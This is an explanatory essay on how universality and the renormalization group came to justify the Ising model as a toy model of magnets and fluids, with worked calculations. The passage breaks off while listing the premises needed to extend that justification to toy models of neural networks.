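# Universality and renormalization as a justification for toy models, from the Ising model to neural networks

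## Why did physicists first distrust the Ising model?

The Ising model is a mathematical description of a magnet in which every atom points up or down and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the basic idea in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved the simplest case for his doctorate. It is a toy model, a deliberately simplified system that researchers study in place of a more complicated one. It omits almost everything physicists know about real magnets, and they have also used it to represent alloys and fluids. It is now one of the most studied objects in physics. Duminil-Copin's *100 years of the (critical) Ising model on the hypercubic lattice* gives it a central part in several upheavals in statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles.

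Physicists can now justify using a model as crude as the Ising model. Near certain phase transitions, materials with quite different microscopic make-ups follow the same numerical laws. This is called universality. The renormalization group, a technique from the 1970s, explains it by showing that most microscopic details stop mattering near those transitions. Researchers also use toy models to study other complicated systems, such as neural networks, but it is much less clear that they have a comparable justification. Physicists themselves had none for the Ising model for about forty years, and most who knew the model doubted that it could teach them much about real matter.

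### Spins on a lattice

Take a lattice, which is a regular grid of sites: a chain in one dimension, a square grid in two, a cubic one in three. Each site i carries a spin σᵢ, a variable that equals +1 (up) or −1 (down). A configuration assigns a value to every site, and its energy is

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − h Σ σᵢ

The first sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbours and the second over all sites. J is the coupling, and h is the strength of an external magnetic field. When J is positive, a pair of equal spins contributes −J to the energy and a pair of opposite spins contributes +J, so an opposite pair has 2J more energy than an equal pair.

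In equilibrium at temperature T, a configuration occurs with probability proportional to its Boltzmann weight, exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Without a field this weight is exp(K Σ σᵢσⱼ), with K = J/kT, so only the ratio of coupling to temperature matters. Agreement between neighboring spins lowers the energy, but disordered configurations vastly outnumber ordered ones, and K sets the balance between the two effects. Dividing a configuration's weight by the sum of the weights of all configurations, called the partition function, gives its probability. This sum is hard to evaluate because even a grid of 6 by 4 sites has 2²⁴ configurations, nearly 17 million, and a perfectly sharp transition can occur only in the limit of infinitely many sites.

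Iron loses its magnetism when heated past about 770 °C. Such an abrupt change in a material's state is called a phase transition. The order parameter of a transition is a quantity that is zero on one side and non-zero on the other. For iron it is the magnetization M, the average spin that remains when the external field goes to zero. M shrinks smoothly to zero as the temperature rises, whereas the density of water drops in a jump when water boils. Physicists call the smooth kind of transition continuous, and the temperature (or other setting) at which it happens is a critical point. Fluids also have critical points, where the pressure is high enough that the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. The order parameter there is the difference between their densities.

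Two more terms describe the approach to a critical point. The correlation length is the distance over which parts of a system fluctuate together. In a hot magnet it may span a few atoms; it grows as the temperature nears the critical value and becomes infinite there. A critical exponent is the power with which some quantity vanishes or diverges on the way. For the magnetization just below the critical temperature T_c,

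M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and β is the exponent. If β is 1/2, the temperature must come four times closer to T_c for M to halve. If β is 1/3 it must come eight times closer, and if β is 1/8, 256 times closer. The exponent fixes neither T_c nor the overall size of M, so two magnets with very different critical temperatures can share one.

### Ising's wrong turn

Lenz wanted an explanation of ferromagnetism, the permanent magnetism of iron, and as Folk (2022) recounts in *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model*, he gave the problem to Ising. Ising solved the chain exactly. In present-day notation his magnetization per spin is

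M = sinh(h/kT) / √(sinh²(h/kT) + e^(−4K))

As the field h goes to zero, the numerator vanishes, while e^(−4K) stays positive at every temperature above absolute zero. So M vanishes with the field, and the chain is never a permanent magnet. This is because reversing a stretch of the chain breaks agreement only at its two ends, which takes an energy of 4J however long the stretch is. Heat will always produce such breaks in a long enough chain. Even at K = 3, a very low temperature, the correlation length is finite, at about 200 sites.

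This disappointed everyone involved, and Ising tried to rescue the idea. He allowed the spins extra sideways orientations, then added interactions between next-nearest neighbours, and still found no ferromagnetism. Finally, for three dimensions, *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism* (1925) considers n₁ chains side by side, coupled so strongly that adjacent spins in different chains always point the same way. Each layer then flips as a unit, so the crystal acts as a single chain of layers, and the old formula applies with the magnetic moment and the energy of a break both multiplied by n₁. The magnetization still vanished with the field. Ising expected this limiting case to favour magnetism more than a general crystal would, so he concluded that the three-dimensional model had no ferromagnetism either.

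The mistake was to keep n₁, the number of chains, fixed. A fixed number of chains forms a thick rod, which is effectively one-dimensional because a break across it takes only a finite amount of energy. In a crystal that extends in every direction, n₁ grows without limit, so the term under the square root, e^(−4n₁K), goes to zero and the same formula gives a magnet.

The historian of physics Martin Niss (2005), in *Phenomena, Models and Understanding*, found that Ising was more careful in his 1924 thesis, where he said only that the three-dimensional result was to be expected, than in the published paper, where he claimed to have shown it. In the thesis, Ising also suggested two possible reasons for the failure. Either his assumptions about the forces (their short range, or the lower energy of agreeing neighbours) were inadequate, or Boltzmann's statistics did not apply to ferromagnets. Both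 guesses were wrong. The model failed because the chain has only one dimension, a simplification Ising had made for convenience and believed he had dealt with. His exact solution was correct for the chain, but it gave him no way to tell which of the chain's features would carry over.

Some of Ising's contemporaries doubted his claim that the three-dimensional model would not magnetize. According to *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), Karl Herzfeld pointed out in 1925 that the claim still needed proof. Werner Heisenberg suspected that enough neighbours, probably more than eight per atom, would produce a magnet, and Wolfgang Pauli also guessed that the three-dimensional model would magnetize. Others took Ising's claim for granted. Rudolf Peierls later recalled hearing a mathematician assert it without proof in a talk, and going home determined to refute him.

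Peierls published his refutation in 1936. He considered a two-dimensional sheet of mostly up spins and drew a line wherever an up spin adjoins a down spin, so that every island of down spins has an outline. Each unit of length adds 2J of energy to an outline and so multiplies its Boltzmann weight by e^(−2K), while the number of possible outlines grows by at most a factof about four per unit. At low temperature the weight falls faster than the number grows, so large islands are rare. By Niss's account, once 4e^(−2K) falls below 0.8, the outlines enclose fewer than a quarter of the spins and the sheet keeps a net magnetization. That happens at a little over half the true critical temperature. In a chain, the boundary of a reversed stretch is always two points, however long the stretch, so long stretches are not suppressed in this way. Mathematicians later found a gap in the proof, which Robert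 Griffiths closed using the same approach.

Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier located the transition in 1941. They found a transformation that pairs each low temperature with a high one, so a singularity at one implies a singularity at the other. If there is only one transition, it must occur at the temperature that pairs with itself, where sinh(2J/kT_c) = 1, or kT_c ≈ 2.27J. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly in zero field. He showed that its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, grows logarithmically without limit as the temperature approaches T_c.

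### The exponent of one half

Onsager's result was awkward because every approximation physicists had used on such problems gave something else. The main one was mean-field theory, which replaces a spin's actual neighbours with their average. Suppose each spin has z neighbours and the average spin is m. The neighbours then act like a field of strength zJm, and a lone spin in that field has the average tanh(zJm/kT). But the spin is no different from its neighbours, so this average must equal m:

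m = tanh(zJm/kT)

Above the critical temperature T_c, where kT_c = zJ, the only solution is m = 0. Just below T_c, expanding tanh for small m gives m² ≈ 3(1 − T/T_c), so m vanishes with exponent 1/2. Pierre Weiss's theory of ferromagnetism, Johannes van der Waals's theory of gases, and a theory of alloys by Lawrence Bragg and Evan Williams all use this kind of averaging. They give the same exponents for corresponding quantities in any number of dimensions.

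Lev Landau reached the same place in 1937 without mentioning atoms. He assumed that near T_c one can expand the free energy, the quantity that a system in equilibrium minimizes, in powers of the order parameter:

F = F₀ + a(T − T_c)M² + bM⁴

with a and b positive. Odd powers drop out because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged. Above T_c the minimum lies at M = 0. Below it, the minimum lies at M² = a(T_c − T)/2b, and the exponent is 1/2 once more. The lattice, the strength of the forces and the dimension do not appear in the answer. So the "classical" theories, as physicists came to call them, already implied that very different systems should behave alike near a critical point.

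Mean-field theory gave wrong results for the Ising model. It predicts a transition at kT = 2J in Ising's chain, where z is 2, although Ising had proved that none exists. In two dimensions it puts T_c far too high, at kT = 4J. In 1952 Chen Ning Yang published a derivation of the two-dimensional magnetization that gave β = 1/8, whereas mean-field theory gives 1/2. One percent below T_c, the exact two-dimensional magnetization is still 69% of its maximum, against 17% in mean-field theory. Mean-field theory averages over each spin's neighbours, so it ignores fluctuations, the patches of up and down spins that form and dissolve together. Close to the critical point, these patches occur at every size.

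One could put such failures down to the oddity of flat magnets. It was harder to do that with fluids. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of liquid and vapour for several substances after dividing each temperature and density by its value at that substance's critical point. The points fell on one curve. A lecture note, the University of Rhode Island's *Law of corresponding states*, gives his fit for the density gap, in these reduced units, as

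ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ≈ (7/2)(1 − T/T_c)^(1/3)

The exponent is near 1/3, but van der Waals's equation gives 1/2. One percent below the critical temperature, that equation predicts a difference between the liquid and gas densities of about 0.40 of the critical density, while Guggenheim's formula gives 0.75. Different fluids did behave alike, as the classical theories had implied, but the exponent in those theories was too far off for a small correction to fix. Nearly twenty years passed before anyone compared numbers like these with the Ising model.

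### A mathematical fiction

Niss argues, with good evidence, that Ising's own negative result does not explain why physicists distrusted the model for so long, though it is often given as the reason. Heisenberg and Pauli never accepted Ising's claim that the model does not magnetize in three dimensions, yet they thought no better of it as a picture of iron. Peierls proved that the model does magnetize, and in the same paper called it "only of mathematical interest."

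Physicists distrusted the Ising model because it conflicted with the quantum mechanical account of magnetism. In 1928 Heisenberg traced ferromagnetism to the exchange interaction, a quantum effect between electron spins. Each spin has three components that do not commute, meaning they cannot all have definite values at once. The Ising model keeps only the component along the field. John Van Vleck, a leading authority on magnetism, thought the missing components were often physically important, and in 1945 he described the model as in a sense "a purely mathematical fiction." The Heisenberg model keeps all three components and allows spin waves, in which many spins each tilt slightly and the tilt travels through the crystal. The Ising model does not allow these waves, because its spins can only point up or down.

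This objection was reasonable. Anyone who wanted to know how iron behaves at low temperature was right to prefer the Heisenberg model, and most physicists who studied the Ising model agreed with its critics. Onsager justified his choice by the lack of mathematical methods for anything better. He thought a solvable model with a transition was worth having, even if it was far from natural crystals. Some physicists had doubted that statistical mechanics could produce a sharp transition without approximation, and the model showed that it could. Few expected more of it. Freeman Dyson admired Yang's 1952 calculation but told him he was disappointed to see such skill used on so unimportant a problem. Colleagues joked about people catching "the Ising disease". In *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* (Quanta Magazine, 2020), Niss said the model "was considered fishy."

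The Ising model was the preferred model in the theory of alloys, where a two-valued variable naturally describes which of two kinds of atom occupies a site. By 1959 experimenters had also found a rare-earth compound, dysprosium ethyl sulphate, whose crystal structure holds its spins to one axis so firmly that the model fits it well. But these special cases did little to improve the model's standing in the study of ordinary magnets or gases.

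The Ising model can also describe a gas if an up spin stands for a site that holds an atom and a down spin for an empty one. In 1952 Tsung-Dao Lee and Yang showed that this "lattice gas" is mathematically equivalent to the Ising magnet, with density in place of magnetization. But specialists in condensation preferred a model in which atoms move continuously through space, and through the 1950s nobody compared the lattice gas with a real gas.

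### Argon, oxygen and xenon

Comparing the three-dimensional model with experiment required numerical predictions, but nobody had solved the model exactly, and nobody has since. During the 1950s, Cyril Domb's group at King's College London produced approximate predictions by expanding quantities such as the specific heat as power series that start from very high or very low temperature. They calculated as many exact terms as they could and extrapolated to the critical point. A finite number of terms proves nothing about a singularity, as Domb admitted, but the method worked well where it could be checked against Onsager's solution. Even this group made only one thorough comparison with experiment, using measurements on nickel from the 1920s.

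Then better data arrived from gases. In 1962 Alexander Voronel' and colleagues in Moscow reported that the specific heat of argon climbs steeply at its critical point, roughly as a logarithm, where classical theory allows only a finite jump. Oxygen behaved the same way. In 1964 Michael Fisher, who had worked with Domb, set these results and older measurements on xenon beside the lattice gas, and Yang and his brother made their own comparison. The figures that Niss collects from this period look like this:

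| Near the critical point | Classical theories | Three-dimensional lattice gas | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the density gap between liquid and gas | 1/2 | 0.303 to 0.318 | 0.345 ± 0.015 (xenon) |
| Exponent with which the compressibility diverges | 1 | 5/4 | above 1.1 (xenon) |
| Specific heat | finite jump | grows without limit | grows without limit (argon, oxygen) |
| Power of the density change to which the pressure change is proportional, at T_c | 3 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | about 4.2 (xenon, carbon dioxide, hydrogen) |

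The agreement was far from perfect. In the last row the lattice gas does nearly as badly as the classical theories, and Fisher thought the remaining discrepancy in the first row was a real defect of the model. Below the critical temperature, the computed specific heat of argon had about the right shape but clearly the wrong size. Still, the lattice gas was much closer than the classical theories on the density gap, and it produced the divergence in the specific heat that they ruled out. Fisher called the result for the density gap remarkable and inferred from it that only the grosser features of the model, in particular its dimension and the short range of its forces, seemed essential for describing critical behaviour.

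Niss's *History of the Lenz–Ising Model 1965–1971* describes the shift in opinion in the early 1960s as quite sudden, and his dissertation credits it mainly to these gas measurements. The historian Stephen Brush instead pointed to a mathematical technique introduced in 1961 that extracted more information from the series. Yang, looking back in 1995, added the growing idea of universality and new relations between exponents. Niss answers that reliable series results had existed before 1961 but nobody had compared them with gases, and that the early idea of universality came from studying the Ising model alone, so it could hardly show that the model applied to anything else. His account seems the most plausible, partly because physicists came to trust the model for its accurate numerical results without coming to see it as more realistic. In lectures of 1964 Fisher still ranked the lattice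 gas below the continuous model of a gas and the Ising magnet below the Heisenberg model.

The Ising model had mixed success with magnets. Domb and the Dutch physicist A. R. Miedema found that it agreed fairly well with measurements near one degree above absolute zero on certain cobalt salts, whose spins lie along a single direction. The Heisenberg model did better for common ferromagnets such as nickel, and in a 1966 review George Benedek judged the Ising model inadequate for a real ferromagnet. The Ising model therefore worked for gases, but only for magnets whose spins had a preferred axis.

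It was odd that the lattice gas came closer to xenon's critical behavior than van der Waals's equation did. Xenon atoms move through continuous space and attract one another at a distance, while the atoms of the lattice gas sit one to a site and interact only with atoms on neighboring sites. Van der Waals's equation at least lets the atoms move, but it gives an exponent of 1/2 for the density gap. The lattice gas gives about 0.31, and the value for xenon is about 0.345. Fisher had remarked on the grosser features that seemed to matter, but in 1964 neither he nor anyone else could explain why the other details did not.

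## How does renormalization show that microscopic details stop mattering?

Two years later Leo Kadanoff, then at the University of Illinois, gave a partial answer in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc* (Kadanoff, 1966). He divided the Ising lattice into cells, treated each cell as one large spin, and argued that the large spins form another Ising model at a slightly different temperature. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson of Cornell University turned this picture into a method of calculation, the renormalization group (RG), which repeatedly averages out fine detail, rescales what remains, and tracks how the description changes. Repetition shrinks the effect of most details, so systems that differ at the atomic scale can have the same large-scale description.

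Wilson won the 1982 Nobel Prize for this work. According to Physics Today's *Wilson wins Nobel prize for theory of critical phenomena* (1982), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited him with a complete theory of behaviour close to the critical point and methods for numerical calculation.

### Blocks of spins

Kadanoff considered an Ising model close to its critical temperature, where the correlation length may span thousands of sites. He divided the lattice into cells L sites wide, with L large but much smaller than the correlation length. He assumed that the spins within a cell mostly point the same way, so that one number, +1 or −1, can represent the whole cell, and that each cell interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Under these assumptions, the cells form another Ising model, with its own coupling and field.

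The cell model is further from its critical point than the original, because a correlation length of 1,000 sites is only 100 cells when each cell is 10 sites wide. Write t for the fractional distance from the critical temperature, (T − T_c)/T_c, h for the external field divided by kT, and d for the number of dimensions. Both models describe the same magnet, so they must agree about its free energy. A cell holds L^d sites. For the part of the free energy per site that is singular at the critical point, this means

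f(t, h) = L^(−d) f(t′, h′)

where the primes mark the cell model's values. The equation can hold for every choice of L only if the new values are powers of L times the old ones:

t′ = L^(y_t) t and h′ = L^(y_h) h

Kadanoff could not calculate the constants y_t and y_h, but the critical exponents follow from them. The magnetization M is proportional to the rate at which the free energy changes with the field, so differentiating with respect to h gives

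M(t) = L^(y_h − d) M(L^(y_t) t)

L is arbitrary, so one can choose it so that L^(y_t)|t| = 1. The last factor is then a fixed number, and M ∝ |t|^((d − y_h)/y_t). For the two-dimensional Ising model, y_t is 1 and y_h is 15/8, which gives an exponent of 1/8, the value Yang derived in 1952.

Physicists had been estimating nine such exponents separately. Kadanoff derived seven relations among them, which left only two of the nine free, though he was less confident in one of the relations than in the others. None of the relations was new. The chemist Benjamin Widom had shown in 1965 that most of them follow if the free energy has a certain mathematical form, but he had no strong reason to expect that form. Kadanoff's argument from the cells provided a reason, as Wegner recalls in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff* (2016). In two dimensions the known exponents satisfy the relations exactly. In three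 dimensions Kadanoff found one set of values that satisfied all seven relations and lay within about two and a half standard deviations of the existing numerical estimates.

This argument still covered only the Ising model. It did not give values for y_t and y_h or explain why xenon should share them. Mandal (2017), *The Wilsonian Revolution in Statistical Mechanics and Quantum Field Theory*, lists what was missing, based on a conversation Kadanoff had with a colleague after Wilson's prize. Kadanoff had not recognized the importance of fixed points, had followed too few couplings, and had no workable way to carry out the transformation.

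### Wilson's procedure

Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, placed critical points among the problems that involve many length scales at once. Patches of aligned spins occur at every size from one atom to the whole sample, so no single round of averaging can deal with them all. His procedure handles a narrow range of sizes in each round:

1. Describe the system by a list of couplings, one for every kind of interaction that its symmetries allow. Most of them may start at zero.
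2. Coarse-grain: sum over the finest-scale variables and keep the rest, so that the partition function stays the same.
3. Rescale: shrink all lengths until the spacing of the remaining variables equals the original spacing.
4. Read off the couplings of the coarser system and start again from those.

Each round of coarse-graining moves the system to a new point in the space of couplings, and physicists call the path it traces a flow. The flow can't be reversed, because many fine-grained systems have the same coarse-grained version. Lesne points out in *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* that the transformations therefore form only a semi-group, despite the name "renormalization group".

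A fixed point is a description that the transformation leaves unchanged. If one round of the transformation coarsens lengths by a factor b, the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, falls by the same factor. At a fixed point it must also stay the same, so it can only be zero or infinite. Fixed points with zero correlation length describe fully ordered or fully disordered matter. A critical point has an infinite correlation length, so a flow that starts there can lead only to a fixed point with infinite correlation length.

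### Adding random numbers

The procedure also works on a problem in pure probability. The central limit theorem states that the sum of many independent random numbers, suitably rescaled, approaches a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) whatever their individual distribution, provided their variance is finite. In *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, Jona-Lasinio derives the theorem by renormalization.

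The procedure can start from any distribution with mean zero. Coarse-graining adds two independent numbers drawn from it, and rescaling divides their sum by √2. The distribution of the result is the starting point for the next round. After ten rounds, the result is the sum of 1,024 of the original numbers, divided by 32.

The cumulants of a distribution play the part of the couplings. They are a series of numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with a Gaussian's. Cumulants of independent numbers add, so adding two copies doubles every cumulant. Dividing a number by √2 divides its nth cumulant by 2^(n/2). One round therefore gives

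κ′ₙ = 2^(1−n/2) κₙ

The variance (n = 2) stays the same. The third cumulant shrinks by a factor of 0.71 in each round, the fourth by half, and higher ones faster still. When the variance is 1, the third and fourth cumulants are the skewness and the excess kurtosis. Two quite different starting points, a fair coin that scores +1 or −1 and the random wait between clicks of a Geiger counter (shifted to mean zero, with the unit of time chosen to make the variance 1), change like this:

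| Numbers added | Coin: skewness | Coin: excess kurtosis | Wait: skewness | Wait: excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1,024 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

A Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point of the transformation, because its only nonzero cumulant is the second, which the transformation preserves. The distributions for the coin and the Geiger counter both flow towards it. The theorem is a small case of universality, and the formula for the cumulants shows why it holds. By the same formula, the mean (n = 1) grows by a factor of √2 in each round, so a distribution whose mean is not exactly zero drifts away from the fixed point.

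Distributions with infinite variance do not flow to the Gaussian. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but has far heavier tails. The sum of two independent Cauchy numbers is spread exactly twice as widely as one of them, so the distribution keeps widening if each sum is divided by √2. Dividing by 2 instead leaves the distribution unchanged, which makes it a fixed point. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that changing the rescaling factor produces a family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, and identifies which starting distributions approach each one.

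The theorem also assumes independence, and spins near a critical point are far from independent. In a hot magnet, blocks much wider than the correlation length hardly affect one another, so their total magnetizations follow a Gaussian. At the critical point, no block is wide enough. Jona-Lasinio analyzes a hierarchical model, in which spins pair into blocks, blocks pair into larger blocks, and every level has its own coupling. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations of a block's total grow faster than the square root of the number of spins, so the total must be divided by a larger factor for its distribution to converge. The limit is still Gaussian if the coupling weakens slowly from level to level, but if it weakens faster, the limit is a non-Gaussian distribution with its own fixed point.

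### The chain, two sites at a time

Ising's chain is one of the few systems with interacting spins on which anyone can carry out the procedure exactly. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group* and *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) both work through it. Number the spins along the chain and sum over every even-numbered one. Physicists call this decimation. The spin σ₂ appears in the Boltzmann weight only through its bonds to σ₁ and σ₃, so summing over its two values gives

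e^(K(σ₁+σ₃)) + e^(−K(σ₁+σ₃)) = 2 cosh K(σ₁ + σ₃)

If σ₁ and σ₃ agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, it equals 2. One can write a quantity with only these two values as A e^(K′σ₁σ₃), the weight of a direct bond between σ₁ and σ₃ with a new coupling K′. Matching the two cases requires A e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A e^(−K′) = 2. Dividing one equation by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

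The constant A contributes to the total free energy but does not affect the probabilities. The odd-numbered spins therefore form an Ising chain with half as many sites, twice the spacing and coupling K′. After rescaling, the same formula applies again.

A chain that starts at K = 1 goes to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 in four rounds. A colder chain takes longer. When K is large, each round lowers it by only about 0.35, and a chain that starts at K = 3 is still at 0.29 after eight rounds. Each remaining spin then stands for 256 of the original sites, which is more than the correlation length of about 200, so neighbouring spins have little influence on each other.

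The formula has fixed points only at K = 0, which describes independent spins, and at K = ∞, which describes a chain at absolute zero. Since K′ is smaller than K for every finite coupling, all chains above absolute zero flow to K = 0. Even a very cold chain therefore looks disordered from far enough away, so the chain has no phase transition. Ising reached the same conclusion from his exact solution, but the flow also shows which features of the chain matter. The starting value of K only affects how many rounds the chain takes to reach disorder.

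### The square lattice, approximately

Decimation is less tidy in two dimensions. Summing over every second spin of a square lattice, in a chequerboard pattern, links the four neighbours of each removed spin to one another. The remaining lattice has the usual coupling between nearest neighbours, but also a diagonal coupling between second neighbours and a term that depends on the product of four spins. If the original lattice is at the critical coupling, K = 0.441, the formulas in *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) give a new nearest-neighbour coupling of 0.275, a diagonal coupling of 0.137 and a four-spin coupling of −0.036. Further rounds keep adding couplings of longer range, without end.

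Calculations therefore need an approximation, and a careless one can remove the phase transition. Keeping only the nearest-neighbour coupling gives K′ = ¼ ln cosh 4K. As in the chain, K′ is smaller than K for every finite K > 0, so the square lattice would have no magnetic phase, although Peierls proved that it has one.

Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a better shortcut in the 1970s, and MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* gives it in full. Keep the spins on every second row and every second column, one in four of the total. The bonds that cause trouble are those that do not lie on the lines between the surviving spins. Instead of deleting these bonds, Migdal and Kadanoff moved each one sideways onto the nearest parallel line, so every bond on the surviving lines has strength 2K. The spins at the midpoints of the lines then have only two neighbours each, and the formula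 for the chain applies with 2K in place of K:

K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

Zero and infinity are fixed points again, but now both attract the flow, and between them lies a third fixed point at K* ≈ 0.305. Lattices that start slightly to either side of it end up in opposite places:

| Rounds | Start at K = 0.300 | Start at K = 0.310 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
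| 6 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.94 |

The lattice that starts at 0.300 becomes disordered, while the one that starts at 0.310 becomes strongly ordered, meaning it is a magnet. The fixed point is the critical point of the approximate model.

The correlation-length exponent ν, defined by ξ ∝ |K − K*|^(−ν) where ξ is the correlation length, follows from the speed at which the two lattices part. Close to K* one round multiplies the deviation K − K* by the slope of the formula, which is 2 tanh 4K* ≈ 1.679. The same round halves the correlation length in lattice units. So a deviation 1.679 times larger must go with a correlation length half as long:

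1.679^(−ν) = ½, and so ν = ln 2 / ln 1.679 ≈ 1.34

The slope is the eigenvalue of the transformation at its fixed point. The exponent depends only on this slope and the factor of 2 in length, not on the magnet's starting temperature.

The exact values are K_c ≈ 0.441 and ν = 1, so the approximation is well off on both, although it is closer than mean-field theory, which gives K_c = 0.25 and ν = 1/2. Moving the bonds changes the system. *The Merged Potts-Clock Model* (2023) explains that the formula is exact for a hierarchical lattice, a network built by repeatedly replacing every bond with a small cluster of bonds, so 1.34 is the correct exponent for that lattice. Renormalization does not remove the change, because Migdal and Kadanoff's step repeats it at every scale, whereas a detail of the atomic lattice exists at only one. There is also no small parameter in which to expand to improve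 the result systematically. In three dimensions, where the method moves more bonds, it does worse, with K* ≈ 0.065 against a true value of about 0.222 and ν ≈ 1.07 against 0.63.

The critical exponent can stay the same when the details of the method change. The University of Tokyo's *Simple Real-Space RG Transformations* (2024) sums over the midpoint spins before moving the bonds instead of after. This moves the fixed point from 0.305 to 0.609, on the other side of the true value, but the exponent is still 1.34. Changing the variable from K to 2K turns one recipe into the other, and such a change alters the position of a fixed point but not the eigenvalue there. More generally, Jona-Lasinio points out that RG transformations related by a smooth change of variables must have the same critical exponents. Transformations that are not equivalent in this way can give different exponents. Theo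 Niemeijer and J. M. J. van Leeuwen's scheme, which groups the spins of a triangular lattice in threes and lets the majority decide, gives 1.13 at the same rough level of approximation.

### Relevant and irrelevant details

With several couplings K_a instead of one, the slope becomes a table of slopes. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, sets out the standard recipe. Near a fixed point with couplings K*_a, one round changes the deviations according to

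K′_a − K*_a ≈ Σ_b T_ab (K_b − K*_b)

where T_ab is the rate at which the new coupling K′_a changes with the old coupling K_b. Certain combinations of the deviations, corresponding to the eigenvectors of T, do not mix with the others. One round multiplies each of them by its own eigenvalue λ, which physicists write as λ = b^y, with b the factor by which the round coarsens lengths. If y is positive, the combination grows with every round and physicists call it relevant. If y is negative, it shrinks and is irrelevant. If y is zero, it is marginal, and only a calculation beyond the linear approximation can show whether it slowly grows, slowly shrinks or stays put.

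In the central limit theorem, where each round doubles the number of terms (b = 2), the nth cumulant has y = 1 − n/2. The mean is therefore relevant (y = ½), the variance is marginal (y = 0), and the skewness and excess kurtosis are irrelevant (y < 0). The variance stays exactly constant from round to round, so each variance has its own Gaussian fixed point.

The Ising chain has an exact solution, so it can be used to check renormalization. The MIT notes show that near the fixed point at absolute zero, one round of renormalization multiplies the field h by 2 and e^(−K) by √2, so both are relevant. The correlation length halves each time e^(−K) grows by a factor of √2, so it must be proportional to e^(2K). This matches the exact solution, in which the correlation length at low temperature is e^(2K)/2, or 202 sites at K = 3.

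At the critical point of an ordinary magnet two combinations are relevant, and they correspond to temperature and external field. Their exponents are the numbers y_t and y_h, which Kadanoff could not determine. So an experimenter has to adjust two controls to reach the critical point, which for a fluid are temperature and pressure. All the other details, such as lattice shape or a weak coupling between second neighbours, make up irrelevant combinations.

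A coupling that is "irrelevant" in the technical sense can still have effects. A coupling between second neighbours, for example, changes the critical temperature, because the magnet can then order with weaker coupling between nearest neighbours. But at the new critical temperature, repeated coarse-graining removes the difference, and the magnet approaches the same fixed point as one without the second-neighbour coupling. The RG explains universality through these shared fixed points. The eigenvalues at a fixed point determine the critical exponents, so if xenon flows to the same fixed point as the magnet, it must have the same exponents, even though its atoms and critical temperature are different.

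### Why most details shrink

To work out which details are irrelevant, we need the full space of couplings, which Wilson made manageable by giving up the lattice. In Mandal's account, one replaces the spins with a smooth local magnetization M(x) and writes down the most general energy that the symmetries allow. For an Ising magnet, the energy must stay the same when the sample rotates or M changes sign, so it contains (∇M)², which penalizes variation from place to place, along with M², M⁴, M⁶, (∇²M)² and infinitely many other terms. Coarse-graining sums over the shortest-wavelength ripples in M. This usually creates any allowed terms that were absent at the start, so Wilson insisted on keeping them all.

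As long as the couplings are small, the scale of a description decides their size. Going from a scale a to a larger scale L multiplies the coupling of a term with m derivatives and n powers of M by

(L/a)^(d − m − (d−2)n/2)

For the first few terms the exponent is:

| Term | Three dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| M² | 2 | 2 |
| M⁴ | 1 | 0 |
| M⁶ | 0 | −2 |
| M⁸ | −1 | −4 |
| (∇²M)² | −2 | −2 |

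Most of the infinitely many possible couplings shrink as the length scale grows. In three dimensions, increasing the scale by a factor of 100 reduces the coupling of (∇²M)² by a factor of 10,000. Extra derivatives and extra powers of M both lower the exponent that describes how a coupling changes with scale, so only the simplest terms can survive.

These exponents apply near the fixed point where all the couplings vanish and the magnetization has Gaussian fluctuations. The M² coupling grows there with exponent 2, so ν is 1/2, as in mean-field theory. Above four dimensions the M⁴ coupling is irrelevant, and the mean-field exponents are correct. In three dimensions it grows and the flow moves away from the Gaussian fixed point, which is why the theories of Landau and van der Waals gave the wrong exponents for iron and xenon.

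Wilson and Fisher found where the flow goes by treating the number of dimensions as a variable and setting it to 4 − ε, with ε small. The M⁴ coupling then grows slowly and stops growing at a second fixed point, where it is still small enough to calculate with. At this Wilson–Fisher fixed point the exponent of M² is 2 − ε/3. In three dimensions ε = 1, so the exponent is 5/3 and ν = 0.6, much nearer to the true 0.63 than the classical 0.5. Since ε = 1 is not small, a good estimate needs further terms in ε. Around the Wilson–Fisher fixed point a deviation in the M⁴ coupling shrinks, with exponent −ε to this order. Whether a detail is relevant therefore depends on the fixed point.

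### What the argument assumes

The argument needs more than a simplified model and an averaging rule. Anyone who wants to justify toy models of something else in this way, neural networks for example, has to find a counterpart for each of these premises:

1. **A space of possible systems.** The real system and the toy model must both be points in one space, and coarse-graining must not lead out of it. Keeping only the nearest-neighbour coupling broke this rule on the square lattice, and the transition disappeared.
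2. **A notion of scale.** There must be a way to tell fine detail from coarse behaviour, and to repeat the same step at each level. Distance does this for magnets. In the central limit theorem the number of terms in the sum does.
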